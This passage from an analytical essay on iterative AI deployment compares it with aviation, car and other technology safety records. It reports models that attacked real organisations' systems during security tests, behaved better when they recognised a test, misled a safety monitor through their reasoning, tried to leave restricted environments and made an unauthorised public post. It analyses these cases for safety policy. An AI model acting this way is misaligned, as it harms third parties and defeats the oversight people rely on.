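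Anthropic's experience shows how easily a failure can go unnoticed. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of roughly 141,000 records had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

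Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models had attacked real targets. In July it thought they had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and pursued their task recklessly. The engineers who returned the Comet to service in 1954 made a similar mistake by acting on the wrong explanation of a crash. Anthropic corrected its account within six weeks, much faster than many of the companies in earlier cases, and arranged for METR, an outside research group, to investigate.

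### Behaving well only while watched

Unlike an aircraft, an AI system may behave differently when it is being inspected, because it can sometimes recognise a test. Anthropic warns that models may notice an evaluation and behave better during it. Pachocki writes that future AIs must hold to human values "regardless of whether they believe they're under human supervision".

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. Until 2015 the company sold diesels whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, which the software could not recognise as a test. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, whereas a capable AI system could acquire such behaviour without anyone intending it, and might also recognise a new kind of test.

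The incidents at Anthropic showed a different problem. In two of the three the company studied closely, the models did harmful things while reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. In the third, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the target was part of the exercise. When Anthropic later recreated the most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions only when they correctly stated that the situation was fake. It is hard to know how those models would act if they thought it was real.

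Real use can expose faults that tests miss, which partly supports the case for deployment. But a system that behaved well only while watched would also behave well during a monitored release. Months without an incident would then be weak evidence of how it would behave with more power and less supervision. This is a serious weakness in iterative deployment, which relies on good behaviour at one stage to justify moving to the next.

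Developers can try to detect such a system by reading its written reasoning or examining its internal activity. Pachocki reports that reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable, partly because models are better at controlling it and can do more without writing it down. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50 per cent.

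OpenAI compares its layers of protection to those in aerospace and nuclear power, where an accident happens only if every layer fails. Such layers protect people well only if they fail for unrelated reasons. In Anthropic's later test, the reasoning the model used to justify its actions also misled the monitor, so both layers could have failed together, much as one bomber crash defeated most of the safeguards at Goldsboro.

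### Whether people would survive the failures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* that such risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". He defined them as risks that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He noted that people's habits for managing danger come from disasters that happened many times and left survivors, such as car accidents, Chernobyl and Bhopal. Those habits may fail against a danger nobody has experienced.

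Bostrom's logic is hard to fault, but it applies only to failures that are unrecoverable. None of the AI incidents of 2026 came close to being unrecoverable. The disagreement is about how likely such a failure is, and even a small chance adds up over many failures. Suppose AI causes 50 serious failures, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being unrecoverable. The chance that all 50 are recoverable is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

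Both numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the risk or knows how many serious failures to expect. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent and that each carries the same risk. People who favour learning from use would say the risk should fall as developers learn, while their critics would say it will rise as AI grows more powerful.

| Risk that a failure is unrecoverable | Chance of getting through 50 failures |
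|---|---|
| Starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each time | About 83 per cent |
| Stays at 1 per cent | About 61 per cent |
| Starts at 1 per cent and rises by a twentieth each time | About 12 per cent |

The result depends heavily on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows. The 2026 evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's recreation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent, but two older models did so in only 21 and 22 per cent. In a separate test of whether models tried to leave their restricted environment, the two newer models had rates of 15 per cent and zero, much lower than any of the older ones. Anthropic cautions that these figures depend on how it built the tests, which were designed to provoke bad behaviour.

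Anthropic also found that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5. It had tried a version with extra training in respecting limits, but chose another that its staff found more usable. It now thinks leaving out the extra training probably contributed to the problem. Anthropic learned from the error, but commercial pressure to make a product convenient can help cause such errors, as happened when car makers decided that safety did not sell.

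### Whether developers can correct the failures

A company can withdraw a model from its own computers far more easily than a car maker can recall a million cars, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded the weights. Even when a company can withdraw a model, correcting the consequences of what the model has already done can be harder. OpenAI quickly closed a public post that its long-running model had made without permission, but other people had already seen it. The post described a faster way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. The leak was harmless, but a dangerous method would have spread in the same way.

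Correction also takes time. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that iterative deployment works best when developers release systems often and change little between releases. He doubts OpenAI's claim that each system will have much the same impact as the last (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which speaks for its author and not the whole institute, similarly objects that "continuous" progress follows a predictable trend but can still be fast. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to leave it more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. Regulators could see this change coming and still not have time to respond. Airlines, by contrast, had decades to learn from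 their accidents. The objection is strong unless AI greatly speeds up safety work too.

### Who has to prove what

Part of the dispute is about OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model. In 2025 OpenAI described this as "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had worked on the release and denied that anyone's reasoning depended on that expectation. He said the release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

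Brundage's account is first-hand and fits the sequence of releases. The caution over GPT-2 was not necessarily a mistake, even though the model turned out to be fairly harmless, because the delay was short and OpenAI could end it at any time. Nolan reports that Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back.

The MIRI piece argues that a company that believes its product could cause irrecoverable harm should have to show that it won't. The piece particularly objects to OpenAI's hope that more intelligent AI will help solve the problem of controlling AI. Nobody knows whether a system could become capable enough to help before it became capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

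Wildavsky would have answered that nobody can prove a new technology harmless, and MIRI's standard, taken literally, might never let a developer proceed. But the amount of proof required can depend on the possible damage. The biologists at Asilomar similarly matched containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. A developer could then release a modest improvement based on ordinary test results, while a system that might escape control would need much stronger evidence before anyone trained or used it.

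### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, nine days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. He accepts some of the case for learning by building. Two important safety methods, training models on human feedback and monitoring their written reasoning, grew out of work on more capable AI. He also thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI built by others, especially by fixing weaknesses in important computer systems.

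Even so, he doesn't believe any laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to act as people want) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards. He wants those standards to become widely mandatory, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them.

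On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours (Fortune, 2026). But the company was speeding up its research while its chief scientist was warning about speed.

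Pachocki's view carries weight because his employer has a strong interest in moving fast. His hope for voluntary slowdowns is less convincing, since Anthropic had already given up its promise to pause on its own. The binding standards he wants would address that problem. They would also fit the history of aviation better than open-ended deployment does, because aviation regulators can ground an aircraft until its maker fixes it.

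### What the historical record can prove

Only a handful of cases have been studied well, and none is very like AI. If one powerful technology in four led to an unrecoverable disaster, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that ten in a row would not (0.75¹⁰). Ten successes would therefore be fairly good evidence against a risk that high, but weak evidence against a risk of one in a hundred. Even these inferences rely on the false assumption that the technologies are random draws from the same group.

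Nobody can observe what would have happened without early deployment. If governments had required safer cars in 1920, fewer people might have died, or the rules might have delayed useful designs. The estimates for steamboats and cars help separate the effects of particular laws and devices from the general trend, but they cannot show how a whole technology would have developed under a different policy.

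People also choose their examples after seeing how the technologies turned out. Cars and aircraft come to mind because they stayed in use long enough to become safe. Leaded petrol and CFCs appear less often in arguments for deployment because governments eventually banned most of their uses.

The worst possible failures create a further bias, because only survivors can study history. Suppose 1,000 planets each go through 50 failures with the 1 per cent risk described above, and an unrecoverable failure kills everyone. About 605 planets would survive. Historians on each of them would count 50 failures and 50 recoveries, just as they would if the risk had been zero.

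Philosophers disagree about how far people should discount their own survival as evidence. The problem weakens the broad claim that humanity has always recovered from its technological mistakes and so will recover from the next one. Near misses like the one at Goldsboro are more informative, because survivors can study them. The figures for boilers, cars and airliners are unaffected, because plenty of people survived to count those accidents.
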